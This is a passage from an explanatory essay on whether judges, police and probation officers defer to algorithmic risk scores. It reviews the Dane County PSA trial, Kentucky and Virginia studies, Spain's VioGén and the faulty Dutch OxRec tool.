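Someone therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters more. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) suggests that equal precision tends to matter more to the person making the decision, and equal error rates to the people being judged. Lewis's judge wants a flag to mean the same thing for every defendant. If Lewis is not going to reoffend, he wants his chance of a wrongful flag to be no higher than anyone else's. More data would not show which of them should prevail, because fairness is, in Chouldechova's words, "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

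Chouldechova calculates the effect of a simple policy that gives flagged people a longer penalty. If flagged people serve 12 months in jail and others serve none, people who would not have reoffended serve an average of 1.8 months in group A and 4.8 months in group B. Officials who cannot make the tool fair by every measure can still make its unfairness matter less by choosing milder consequences for a flag, such as a lift to court.

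They also have to weigh false positives against false negatives. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. If the ratio is 2.6, it makes sense to flag anyone whose risk is above about 28 per cent (1 divided by 3.6). At 15, the threshold falls to about 6 per cent (1 divided by 16). One county could therefore flag a defendant with a 20 per cent risk while another with the same perfectly calibrated tool did not, without either being wrong about the facts.

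### A study that could settle the comparison

In the New York studies, researchers had to infer judges' predictions from their decisions, and the experiments used volunteers instead of judges. A better study would have judges write down, after each bail hearing, the percentage chance that the defendant will miss court if released, without seeing the tool's score, which a clerk would calculate and seal. Researchers could then compare the judges' AUC and calibration with the tool's for the same defendants, without guessing what else the judges cared about. Missed hearings would be a better outcome to predict than arrests because they depend less on where police patrol, but the court would have to check that each summons had arrived.

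The study would still need to know how defendants whom judges would normally jail would behave if released. The court could find out by releasing a random share of the defendants whom judges consider borderline. This would put the public at some risk, so the court would need local approval and would have to exclude anyone it thought likely to be violent. Randomly assigning defendants to lenient and strict judges could provide some of the missing information. Several counties would have to take part, with the tools they already use, because a result for one tool and one group of judges may not hold elsewhere.

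Courts are unlikely to randomly release people whom every judge considers dangerous, so the comparison would stay uncertain for them. But judges already release some high-risk defendants, often because the current charge is minor, and the study would show whether the judges had underestimated their risk. It could also give a clear answer about borderline defendants, whose release now depends most on which judge they get.

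## Do judges still decide for themselves?

Whether Lewis's judge has kept control of his case depends on what she would have decided without the score. Researchers can't find that out by watching her once she has seen the 5 on his sheet. They need similar cases in which the judge saw no score or the tool produced a different recommendation, and only a few courts have provided them.

### The Dane County trial

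In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court commissioner decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can leave on a signature bond, which costs nothing, or must pay cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers from Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab randomly selected half of these hearings and gave the commissioner and the lawyers on both sides the PSA scores and the recommendation from the county's grid. In the other half, they received neither.

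*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 of the cases, about 40 per cent of the total. The researchers could work out the recommendation for every case, so they could also count how often commissioners' decisions matched recommendations the commissioners had not seen.

| | PSA hidden | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
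| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail where the grid recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail where the grid recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Commissioners in this trial agreed with the PSA 70 per cent of the time when they could not see it. Showing it to them raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, or about one hearing in 18. A court that only counted agreements would have concluded that the PSA was guiding three-quarters of its decisions, when most of them would have been the same without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly give the 70 per cent figure as how often judges followed the PSA when they had it.

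The last row of the table shows that the overall use of cash bail hardly changed, even though the grid affected commissioners' decisions. They imposed cash bail more often where the grid recommended it and less often where it did not, and the two changes nearly cancelled out.

Seeing the PSA made no significant difference to commissioners' errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds: cash bail for someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond (a false positive), and a signature bond for someone who then misses court or is arrested again. They also estimated what would have happened if the county had followed the grid in every case. Nobody knows how defendants who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, so the researchers calculated the best and worst possible results. Even with that uncertainty, the grid would have produced more false positives than the commissioners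 did, and more errors overall in predicting violent crime. Llama 3, an open language model given the same facts, was also harsher than the commissioners.

Much of the grid's poor performance may be due to the cutoffs the county chose. The grid recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, far more often than commissioners imposed it, and recommending bail for more people will usually produce more false positives. A more lenient grid based on the same scores might have done better. The comparison also depends on how bad a false negative is relative to a false positive. For violent crime, the commissioners clearly did better unless a false negative is more than about three times as bad. Many of the estimates cited by Chouldechova are above that ratio, where the data could not show which did better.

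*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the final results. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, like Lewis, 58 per cent got a signature bond when the PSA was hidden and 45 per cent when the commissioner could see it. Most of the others moved to bail of $500 or less. Danser, Greiner and colleagues call the changes in commissioners' decisions modest, but for someone with Lewis's score and no savings, a 13-point drop in the chance of leaving without payment matters a great deal.

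The PSA did not improve outcomes. About 28 per cent of defendants were arrested again when the commissioner had the PSA, compared with 27 per cent when the commissioner did not. Missed hearings, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly either. Danser and colleagues suggest that this is because the PSA seems to have sorted Dane County's defendants poorly by risk, and because bail may have little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If so, the crime figures would have looked much the same whether commissioners deferred to the PSA completely or ignored it, and readers can infer little from rearrest rates about who was making the decisions.

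The PSA may also have made decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and stricter for men it rated as risky. Imai, Jiang and colleagues' *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) found suggestive evidence of this in preliminary data.

The trial may also understate the PSA's influence, because the same commissioners decided cases with and without a PSA score. A commissioner who had seen a pending charge count heavily in the PSA in hundreds of cases might have started to give pending charges more weight even when no score was available.

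### Kentucky's recommendation

A 2011 Kentucky law provides evidence on whether judges respond to a tool's prediction or to its advice. At the time, the state's judges set bail by phone, usually within a day of the arrest and after a few minutes' discussion. A court officer described the case and could tell the judge whether the state's points-based tool rated the defendant as low, moderate or high risk. That June, the new law left the scoring unchanged but recommended that judges require no money from anyone rated low or moderate risk. A judge could reject the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

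*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examined about 131,000 of these decisions. With the recommendation, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31 per cent. The share did not rise similarly for high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Judges could already learn the risk level, which suggests that the recommendation did more than inform them.

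Some of that increase may have occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had presumably been ignoring. To separate the two effects, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the cutoff between moderate and high risk, which fell between scores of 13 and 14 on a scale of 0 to 24. Before the law, those just below the cutoff avoided money bail 6.5 percentage points more often, partly because they were labeled moderate rather than high risk and partly because fewer had felony convictions. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points, and the recommendation seems to account for the additional 6.2.

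That estimate still includes some judges who started using risk levels only when the law required it. Albright calculates that judges had already been using them in about 80 per cent of cases, and that correcting for the rest leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points. Since only about 16 per cent of defendants just above the line avoided money bail, this is an increase of 30 to 40 per cent. The figures from before the law are imprecise because they cover less than three months. But release without money bail also rose by about 15 points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, whom judges could already recognise as low risk without a tool.

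Albright thinks the recommendation worked by reducing the blame judges would face for a mistake. A judge who releases a defendant on the legislature's advice can point to that advice if the defendant commits a crime. By contrast, after a man released on low bail in Milwaukee committed a lethal crime, a prosecutor faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. The Kentucky results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Judges might also have respected the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. None of these explanations requires judges to believe that the tool was a better guide to the defendant than their own judgment, so the change need not involve automation bias.

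The rule moved some power from judges to the legislature. It recommended release without money bail for about 90 per cent of defendants, although judges had been releasing only 32 per cent that way. A rule that matched judges' existing practice would have set the cutoff at 4 points instead of 14. Legislators chose a much more lenient policy, and judges became more lenient in response, but less than the policy recommended.

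*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Stevenson's study of more than a million Kentucky cases, found that the law significantly changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of people released. Missed hearings and pretrial crime also rose. Over time, judges went back to their old habits. According to The Intercept (2020), release without bail rose by 13 percentage points at first, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Albright's data end in mid-2013, so her estimate covers only the law's first two years.

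Judges also used their discretion differently, with some following the recommendation more closely than others. In an earlier version of the study, Albright (2023) found that these differences widened the gap in how often Black and white defendants with identical scores received lenient bail.

### Which advice judges refuse

Virginia uses risk scores at sentencing, where a judge has to consider blame as well as risk. In 2002, the state introduced a points tool for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences who would otherwise face jail or prison under its guidelines. Anyone who scores below a cut-off gets a recommendation for an alternative punishment, marked by a ticked box on the cover sheet. The judge can accept or refuse the recommendation without giving a reason, because either sentence counts as complying with the guidelines.

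Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just below the cut-off with people just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The two groups had almost the same scores, so the recommendation influenced judges. Yet fewer than half of the people it covered received the alternative, and judges seem to have used the scores less over time.

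Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores. These effects cancelled out, so incarceration did not change overall among people eligible for the tool. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

The main reason seems to be that judges had aims the tool did not account for. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they get high scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. The tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, but the increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed it. A 22-year-old like Lewis would therefore have benefited from judges' willingness to override the tool. A researcher who assumed that judges cared only about reoffending would count much of this leniency as prediction error. Stevenson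 and Doleac suspect that studies like Kleinberg's overstate judges' mistakes for this reason, even at bail hearings. In the published version of their study (2024), they conclude that always following the tool would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for the young.

Judges also used this discretion unequally. They were more likely to show leniency to white defendants with high scores than to black defendants with the same scores. In the courts where the tool had the most influence, racial disparities grew after its introduction.

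A separate Virginia tool for sex offenders reduced average sentences, the opposite of what was intended, although people who scored just above a cut-off got longer ones. A high score allowed judges to exceed the usual maximum sentence in the guidelines, and a low score left the guidelines unchanged. Several judges told the researchers that they would suffer more for releasing someone who reoffended than for imprisoning someone who would not have. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges who wanted to be lenient, much as Albright thinks the legislature's recommendation did in Kentucky.

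A score can also affect a sentence before the judge becomes involved. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors and defence lawyers can see the score while they negotiate. A judge who approves their agreement may impose a sentence that reflects the score without ever reading it.

The New York City judges whom Goh and colleagues studied usually followed the tool's recommendation to release in misdemeanour cases and usually rejected it in violent felony cases. Their agreement with the tool over misdemeanours may not be deference, since Dane County's commissioners often made the decisions a tool recommended even when they could not see its recommendations. Nobody knows how many of the misdemeanour defendants the New York judges would have released without the tool, because the city did not withhold it from a random half of judges for comparison.

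### Good and bad overrides

A judge who overrides the tool is deciding for herself, but she may decide badly. Angelova and colleagues studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who were legally required to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime. Counting how many released defendants did so would favour strict judges, because they release fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants.

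Suppose a judge and the algorithm each choose 80 of the same 100 defendants to release. If 14 of the judge's choices miss court or are arrested again, compared with 12 of the algorithm's, her overrides have made the predictions worse. The researchers estimated how jailed defendants would have behaved if released by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges, as Kleinberg and colleagues had in New York.

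On average, overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges did no better than if they had chosen which recommendations to override at random. About 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, or about six people, based on Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's count of 62 judges.

The successful judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar in the records. An agency that monitored only override rates could not have told the two groups apart. The groups seem to have differed in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the successful judges gave much more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances when deciding on money bail, while the others gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges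 also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which was a weak predictor of misconduct. After one of their defendants was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became more likely to detain other people who posed little risk.

The two groups had similar politics and years of experience, but the successful judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. With so few judges in the successful group, this difference is weak evidence about whom to appoint. The survey answers suggest that courts could more practically train judges to look for particular facts missing from the score. Such training would help Lewis if it taught his judge to ask why he had missed his hearing.

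These results need not contradict those from Dane County, where commissioners did better than the PSA, because the two studies used different tools and made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues asked whether judges could pick the right people to release while keeping the number released the same. In Dane County, the researchers compared commissioners with a grid that recommended cash bail for many more people than the commissioners did. A judge who ranks defendants poorly could do badly in the first comparison and still do better than the grid in the second by rejecting its excessively harsh recommendations.

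### What scores do to judges' reasoning

Experiments can isolate a score's effects better than court records can, though most use volunteers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe two from 2019. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. Green and Chen found that advice made people's predictions more accurate, but still significantly worse than the algorithm's own.

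Both experiments concerned predictions, but a score could also change what people do with a prediction. Green and Chen tested this in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021) by asking lay participants to make simulated decisions, including whether to release defendants before trial. Participants who saw a risk score became more sensitive to increases in the risk they perceived. In a real court, Lewis's judge might believe he has a 40 per cent chance of being rearrested whether or not she sees his scores. Without them, she might release him because he would lose his job in jail. With a sheet that lists three risks and does not mention his job, she might give the same 40 per cent chance more weight and keep him in jail.

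In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) gave judges a hypothetical case. Information about the defendant's risk made them less likely to incarcerate a relatively affluent defendant but more likely to incarcerate a relatively poor one. Averaging the results for the two defendants would have hidden most of the effect. It's hard to describe this as obedience to the tool, because the judges drew opposite conclusions from the same information depending on the defendant's wealth.

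Judges may also mention a score to justify a decision they have already made. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), Esthappan interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts. The judges cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions, while coping with heavy caseloads, legal duties and public scrutiny. A judge who has already decided to detain Lewis might mention his score of 5 but leave out a low score in the next case. She would still be making the decision herself, but Lewis would find it harder to challenge because his lawyer would be arguing against a number that was not the real reason for it. This adds to the difficulty in *Loomis*, because a score listed among a judge's reasons may not have influenced the decision.

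Other judges barely look at the scores. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed judges and other court officials about a sentencing tool in Pennsylvania and found widespread resistance to it. Judges largely ignored the tool, which Pruss attributes more to local court practices and how information reached them than to a general distrust of algorithms.

Interviews are better at revealing deliberate strategies than unconscious influence. A judge can explain why she ignores a tool or when she finds it useful to cite, but she probably would not know if the first number she saw had anchored her judgement.

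### Does a modest average rule out deference?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude in their 2026 review that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They say the evidence does not suggest over-reliance, citing frequent overrides, the lack of effect on errors in the Dane County trial, and the declining influence of Virginia's tool. They argue that these findings should ease fears of automation bias.

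The first conclusion fits the overall results in Dane County and Virginia, where the tools had little effect on crime or the number of people in jail. It fits less well for people whose treatment depended on the recommendation. In Dane County, defendants with a new-arrest score of 5 were much less likely to get a signature bond when commissioners saw the PSA. In Kentucky, the advice alone made lenient bail 30 to 40 per cent more likely for people near the cutoff. The review does not cite either Kentucky study.

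The review does cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues, which combined 22 studies of what happened when agencies adopted risk tools. It describes the resulting fall in incarceration as small, but the odds ratio of 0.63 is not obviously small, since it would reduce an incarceration rate of 50 per cent to about 39 per cent. Viljoen and colleagues warn that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the true effect could be much smaller. The evidence is too weak to establish that the effect is either large or small.

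The claim that judges rely too much on scores is harder to support. To detect this automation bias, researchers would have to identify cases where other evidence should have outweighed the score and see what judges decided. The court studies only compared judges' decisions with the recommendations or checked whether released defendants later behaved well.

A high override rate does not show that judges decide for themselves in every kind of case, because the overrides may come mostly from one kind. Imagine a court with 800 quick cases and 200 serious ones a year. If its judges override the tool in 5 per cent of the quick cases and 80 per cent of the serious ones, they override it in 200 of 1,000 cases, which looks like independence. But Lewis's car theft case would probably be among the quick ones, where judges override the tool only one time in 20. New York's figures would fit this pattern,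 but they would also fit a court whose judges think carefully about every misdemeanour and usually agree that the defendant should go home.

The declining influence in Kentucky and Virginia is better evidence for Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's view. If judges became dependent on scores, they would probably follow the advice more closely over the years, but in both states they seem to have followed it less. However, Kentucky's advice and Virginia's advice on nonviolent offenders both favoured leniency, and ignoring it let judges return to stricter decisions, which were less likely to get them blamed. Advice to detain someone may not lose influence in the same way, because a judge who ignores it takes on more of the blame if that person commits a crime. Nobody has yet followed judges under both kinds of advice for long enough to find out.

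The evidence so far shows that judges don't generally do whatever the tool recommends. It also shows that recommendations can change decisions even when they add no information. Researchers don't yet know whether judges stop considering other evidence once they have a score.

### Testing whether judges still listen

An experiment could answer that question with Lewis's hospital record. Researchers would ask several hundred bail judges to decide a mock case based on his. Half of the files, chosen at random, would include the record, and half would include his score of 5, so that there were four versions of the file. These results are invented:

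| Judges who release Lewis | No score in the file | Score of 5 in the file |
|---|---|---|
| No hospital record | 50% | 40% |
| Hospital record | 70% | 45% |

In this example, the hospital record raises the release rate by 20 percentage points without a score but by only 5 points with one. The judges with the score have largely stopped responding to a fact that the PSA cannot take into account, which is what automation bias would look like. If the record instead raised the release rate by 20 points in both columns, from 40 to 60 per cent in the second, the score would have made judges stricter without making them less responsive to the explanation.

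Researchers could give some judges three minutes and others 15 to see whether time affects how much they defer. They could also show some judges only the score and others only the grid's recommendation, to test whether Albright's result depends on a legislature having endorsed the advice.

Judges in a mock case know that nobody will go to jail or commit a crime because of their decision, so courts would need to run field trials as well. It would be better to assign the tool to whole courthouses than to individual hearings, so that judges could not carry habits formed with the tool over to cases without a score. The trials should last several years, because the effect in Kentucky faded. They should also report results separately for minor and serious charges, and for recommendations to release and to detain, so that opposite effects could not cancel out in the average.

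Trials on this scale are feasible, and the Access to Justice Lab is running further trials of the PSA in other jurisdictions. Medicine has done far more of this testing than the courts. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025), which uses the Dane County trial as its case study, cites a survey of 41 randomised trials of AI tools in healthcare. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the Dane County trial as the first to test how a risk tool affects judges' decisions in a working court.

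## Do police, probation and parole officials still decide for themselves?

Police and probation officers have less job security and standing than judges, which makes it harder for them to ignore a score. They usually fill in the questionnaire that produces the score, follow their agency's rules for using it, and may have to justify any departure from it to a manager. Officials' discretion varies widely. Spanish police can raise a score, Dutch probation officers could depart from one if they gave reasons, and Louisiana's parole board is no longer allowed to hear a prisoner's case if the score is above low.

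### VioGén: a score that officers can only raise

Spain's interior ministry introduced VioGén in 2007 to help police protect women who report violence by a current or former partner. An officer answers a fixed set of questions about the violence, the man and the woman's circumstances, and the software calculates a risk level from the answers. Until 2025 the levels were negligible, low, medium, high and extreme. Each level has its own protective measures, from occasional contact with the police to a permanent guard. Officers may raise the level if they think it is too low, but they may not lower it.

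Officials told the New York Times in 2024 that officers keep about 95 per cent of the scores. That figure may overstate how often officers agree with the scores, because they can raise a score but not lower it. An officer who thinks a woman is in less danger than her score suggests has to leave it unchanged, and this is recorded as agreement. Officers can correct scores that are too low, which are the more worrying errors, but they changed at most one score in 20.

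A review of 98 homicides found that VioGén had rated 55 of the women as being at negligible or low risk. This could happen even if the system sorted women fairly well. Suppose police assess 100,000 women and put 85,000 of them in the two lowest levels. If 55 of those women are killed, that is about one in 1,500. If 43 of the other 15,000 are killed, that is about one in 350. The women with higher scores would be more than four times as likely to be killed, even with more protection, but more than half the victims would still come from the low-scoring group because it is so much larger.

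In all 55 cases an officer could have chosen medium or above and did not. A count of deaths by risk level can't show whether the officers deferred to the score, because that depends on what they knew. If a woman's neighbour had told them that her husband had bought a gun, and no question on the form covered it, leaving the score at low would look like automation bias. If nothing in front of them pointed to danger, they may have judged for themselves and been wrong.

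Defenders of VioGén compare it with what an officer would do without it. Many officers who take these reports are not specialists in domestic violence, and the form makes all of them ask about the same warning signs. Killings are also so rare among reported cases that any method will miss many of them. The ban on lowering a risk level limits officers' discretion, but it protects a woman whose officer doesn't believe her. That defence doesn't apply when an officer believes her and suspects the form has missed something, but leaves the level unchanged.

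In January 2025 the ministry replaced the system with VioGén 2, which dropped the negligible level, so every woman with an active case is now rated at least low risk. This raises the minimum protection without relying on an officer to override the rating. The change alone does not make officers more likely to notice a woman who should be rated two levels higher.

### OxRec: the last screen before the rating

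Dutch probation officers had more freedom on paper, because they could raise or lower a rating. One of the main tasks of the three Dutch probation organisations is to advise prosecutors and courts about suspects and convicted people. From 2018 until February 2026, officers had to include OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, in every assessment of this kind. They used it about 43,500 times a year, according to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), a report by the Dutch justice inspectorate, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid.

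The officer first gathers information on nine areas of the person's life, such as housing, debts, friends and attitude, and forms a view of the risk. The officer then enters 13 facts into OxRec, which estimates the percentage chance of a new offence and of a new violent offence. For offences of any kind, a chance below 30 per cent is low risk, 30 to 50 per cent is medium and anything higher is high. As soon as the result appears, the software prompts the officer for a final rating. It copies OxRec's percentages and band into the report for the court whether or not the officer agrees, and an officer whose rating differs from the band must explain why.

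Official policy was that OxRec served as a "mirror" for the officer's judgement and never replaced it. Training materials repeated this and said officers could depart from the result. But an internal training podcast also told officers that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. If OxRec rated the risk low and an officer thought it was medium, the podcast suggested that the officer could check whether the percentage was a point or two short of medium and, if so, adjust the rating. Staff did not learn enough about how OxRec works to recognise the people for whom it is less reliable, and the software did not show which facts had raised a score.

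The coin toss comparison was a poor way to explain the statistics. On the AUC scale, where a coin toss scores 0.5, OxRec scored 0.68 when its developers tested it on Dutch data. Given one person who reoffends and one who doesn't, it would rank the wrong person as riskier about a third of the time. An officer who knew both scores might have treated OxRec's prediction as one useful opinion, but one who had heard only about the coin toss had little reason to dispute it.

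The inspectorate interviewed five officers. They said OxRec counted as much as their own assessment in the final rating, left them with less to think through and justify, and could decide the rating in doubtful cases. Some also said they still had to give full reasons for a rating and could depart from the score. Five officers are too few to represent the whole service. The inspectorate describes automation bias and anchoring as risks created by the procedure, but it didn't measure either.

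Officers may also have wanted protection from blame. *Risicotaxatie in de strafrechtstoepassing*, a report by the Raad voor Strafrechtstoepassing en Jeugdbescherming, which advises the Dutch government on how sentences are carried out, observes that behavioural specialists can use the instrument to justify themselves after an incident. It suggests that they might interpret the results more broadly and take more account of the person if there were less emphasis on public safety. Albright gives a similar explanation for why Kentucky's judges followed the legislature's advice, except that there the advice protected them from blame for being lenient.

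### Why agreement is not deference

In 2023 and 2024, officers' final ratings matched OxRec's band in 78 per cent of cases. The figure was 82 per cent for three tools the service uses for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences.

Some agreement would occur by chance. Suppose two people rate cases at random, without looking at them or influencing each other, and each puts 50 per cent in the low band, 30 per cent in medium and 20 per cent in high. Both would choose low in 25 per cent of cases (0.5 × 0.5), medium in 9 per cent and high in 4 per cent, so they would agree 38 per cent of the time.

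Dutch officers agreed with OxRec far more often than that, but they also looked at many of the same facts. Both they and the tool took account of past violence, drug use, work and income. A competent officer who never saw the score would often reach the same band, as Dane County's commissioners did with the hidden PSA in 70 per cent of hearings. Here are two invented services, each with 1,000 cases, that would report the same figure:

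| | Officers who mostly agree already | Officers who mostly follow |
|---|---|---|
| Would have matched the score without seeing it | 700 | 450 |
| Changed their rating to match it | 80 | 330 |
| Kept a different rating | 220 | 220 |
| **Agreement in the records** | **78%** | **78%** |

Officers who disagree with the score defer to it about a quarter of the time in the first service and 60 per cent of the time in the second. The inspectorate accepts that it can't tell from its own figure which service the Netherlands resembled, because nobody knows how officers would have rated the same people without OxRec.

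An earlier statistical study, funded by the probation organisations, analysed all 26,944 assessments that officers completed in the year from August 2018 (van den Berg, Bruggeman and colleagues, 2021, *Validatiestudie risico- en beschermende factoren van de RISC*). It estimated how strongly each part of the assessment was associated with the final rating. OxRec and criminal history had a relatively large influence on the rating of reoffending risk, while psychological functioning, substance use and attitude had slightly less. No single element was decisive, and the researchers concluded that officers were using the procedure as intended.

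That result is evidence against the idea that officers simply copied the score, but weaker evidence about how much the score influenced them. Criminal history affects both the OxRec score and the officer's own view. Long records, high scores and high ratings therefore nearly always occur together, which makes it hard to tell how much of a rating is due to the score and how much to the record. The researchers call their analysis descriptive and offer no verdict.

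The same team gave 59 officers two fictional cases each and found that their final ratings generally agreed well, even where their answers to individual questions agreed less. This consistency is good for defendants, whose ratings should not depend on which officer they get. But it doesn't show that officers decide independently, because they could agree either by reasoning alike or by deferring to the same score.

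An experiment can test whether officers follow a tool's advice because the tool gave it or because they already agreed with it. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Some recommendations matched the officers' professional intuition and others contradicted it, and some came with an explanation of how the system had reached them. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their intuition. Explanations did not affect their trust.

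This eases the worry that officers will obey the system blindly. But if they accept advice only when it confirms their first impression, a good tool won't correct their bad impressions, which is the main argument for having it. It may also make them more confident, because they now have a second opinion that agrees with them. The finding is hard to apply to OxRec, because officers in the experiment could disregard the system freely, while a probation officer who disregarded OxRec had to write down why and send both ratings to court.

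Catalonia's prison service has used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009. It rates prisoners' risks, including violent reoffending and breaking the conditions of their sentence, and staff can change the result. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela and colleagues (2024) asked people, including members of the public, students and professionals who use RisCanvi, to predict reoffending with and without a machine-learning version of the tool. Participants predicted more accurately with the algorithm's help. The professionals did not want a fully automated system, but valued the tool for training and for checking difficult cases. So officers can be right to move their rating towards the score. They are still deciding for themselves if the score made them look at the file again, but not if they changed the rating to avoid having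 to justify a different one in writing.

### Eight years of wrong scores

Deferring to OxRec was riskier than officers could have known, because the service had never run it correctly. The inspectorate read the program code and found three faults dating from 2018. The software swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, so prisoners' scores came out too low and other people's too high. It gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 in predicting general reoffending, instead of the published model's 0.571. It also counted anyone detained for less than six months as a non-prisoner, but the swapped formulas cancelled out this mistake.

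Other problems came from adapting the tool. The original model, built on data about 37,100 Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, includes severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The Dutch test data had no information on this, so the Dutch version assumed that no one had it. An officer could know that a man had psychosis, and that the model was supposed to count it, but have no way to enter it. The Dutch version also defined 11 of its 13 facts differently from the Swedish one. For example, it counted unpaid volunteering and caring for children as having a job.

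Inspectors tested how much the errors mattered by running all of the roughly 2.9 million possible combinations of answers through the model twice, once as its developers intended and once as the service had set it up, with the software faults and missing facts.

| Band the service's version gave | Any new offence | New violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the intended version | 78.8% | 94.2% |
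| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For general reoffending, the band was wrong for about 21 per cent of combinations of answers, usually because it was too low. Each combination was counted once, although some describe thousands of real people and others describe nobody, so the true share among people on probation could be higher or lower. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time", which readers might take to be the rate of failed predictions. The figure measures how often the band differed from the one the intended version would have given, and that version would also have made many wrong predictions.

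Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, disputed the seriousness of the findings in NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026). Fazel said the faults arose in the local software, which the original developers had no part in. The developers had revised the model for Dutch use and published the results, so Fazel said it was wrong to claim it relied on old Swedish data. Fazel added that no more than 3 per cent of people in comparable samples have a severe mental illness, and that the average difference in predicted risk was only about 1 per cent when the developers simulated 100,000 people.

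The first of these points is fair, and the simulation may well use a more realistic mix of people than the inspectorate's did. The second is only partly right. The revision lowered everyone's predicted risk to fit Dutch reoffending rates, but it kept the Swedish weights for factors such as age and drug use. A small average error can also hide large individual errors if some scores are too high and others too low. In the inspectorate's simulation, 75 per cent of the general scores were too low, by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and the rest were too high, by an average of 6.2. The average error is only about 2 points if the high and low errors are allowed to offset each other, but about 5 points if they are not. NL Times does not report which kind of average Fazel meant. For someone whose correct score is 52 per cent, an error of 5 points can make the difference between high and medium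 risk.

Officers reviewed tens of thousands of these scores a year without exposing the faults. This is not fair evidence of deference, because an officer sees one score at a time, without the weights, and often never learns whether the person reoffended. A careful officer can notice that a score doesn't suit a particular person, but can't tell that 34 per cent should have been 39 when a fault shifts everyone's score a little. The organisation was responsible for checking the software, and the inspectorate found that it had not tested the program well enough to catch the errors.

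The errors may also have reached judges twice, through OxRec's estimate and through the probation officer's assessment. The inspectorate found 97 published court rulings that mention the estimate. A judge who reads that OxRec and the officer both rated a man low risk may take these for two independent opinions, even though the officer saw OxRec's rating just before giving their own.

Jessica Westerik, who directs the largest of the three organisations, told Dutch television that she could not rule out early releases or longer sentences because of OxRec, but thought them very unlikely. She has little basis for that confidence, because the human involvement that was meant to make OxRec safe also made its effects untraceable. The justice ministry told parliament in its *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) that nobody can establish afterwards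 whether the faults changed officers' advice, because the advice rested on a human judgement that no one can reconstruct.

The organisations' boards learned of the first findings in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026. A member of parliament asked why it had not stopped sooner. The state secretary answered that a responsible pause first needed new working arrangements and that an earlier date had not been possible, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (2026). Officers could already override OxRec's result in individual cases if they gave reasons, but the organisation needed months to prepare to work without it. Officers now rely on the structured questionnaire and on review by a colleague. The service wants to bring OxRec back once it is repaired. It must also determine whether OxRec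 is a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, as the inspectorate believes.

### TIGER: when the law follows the score

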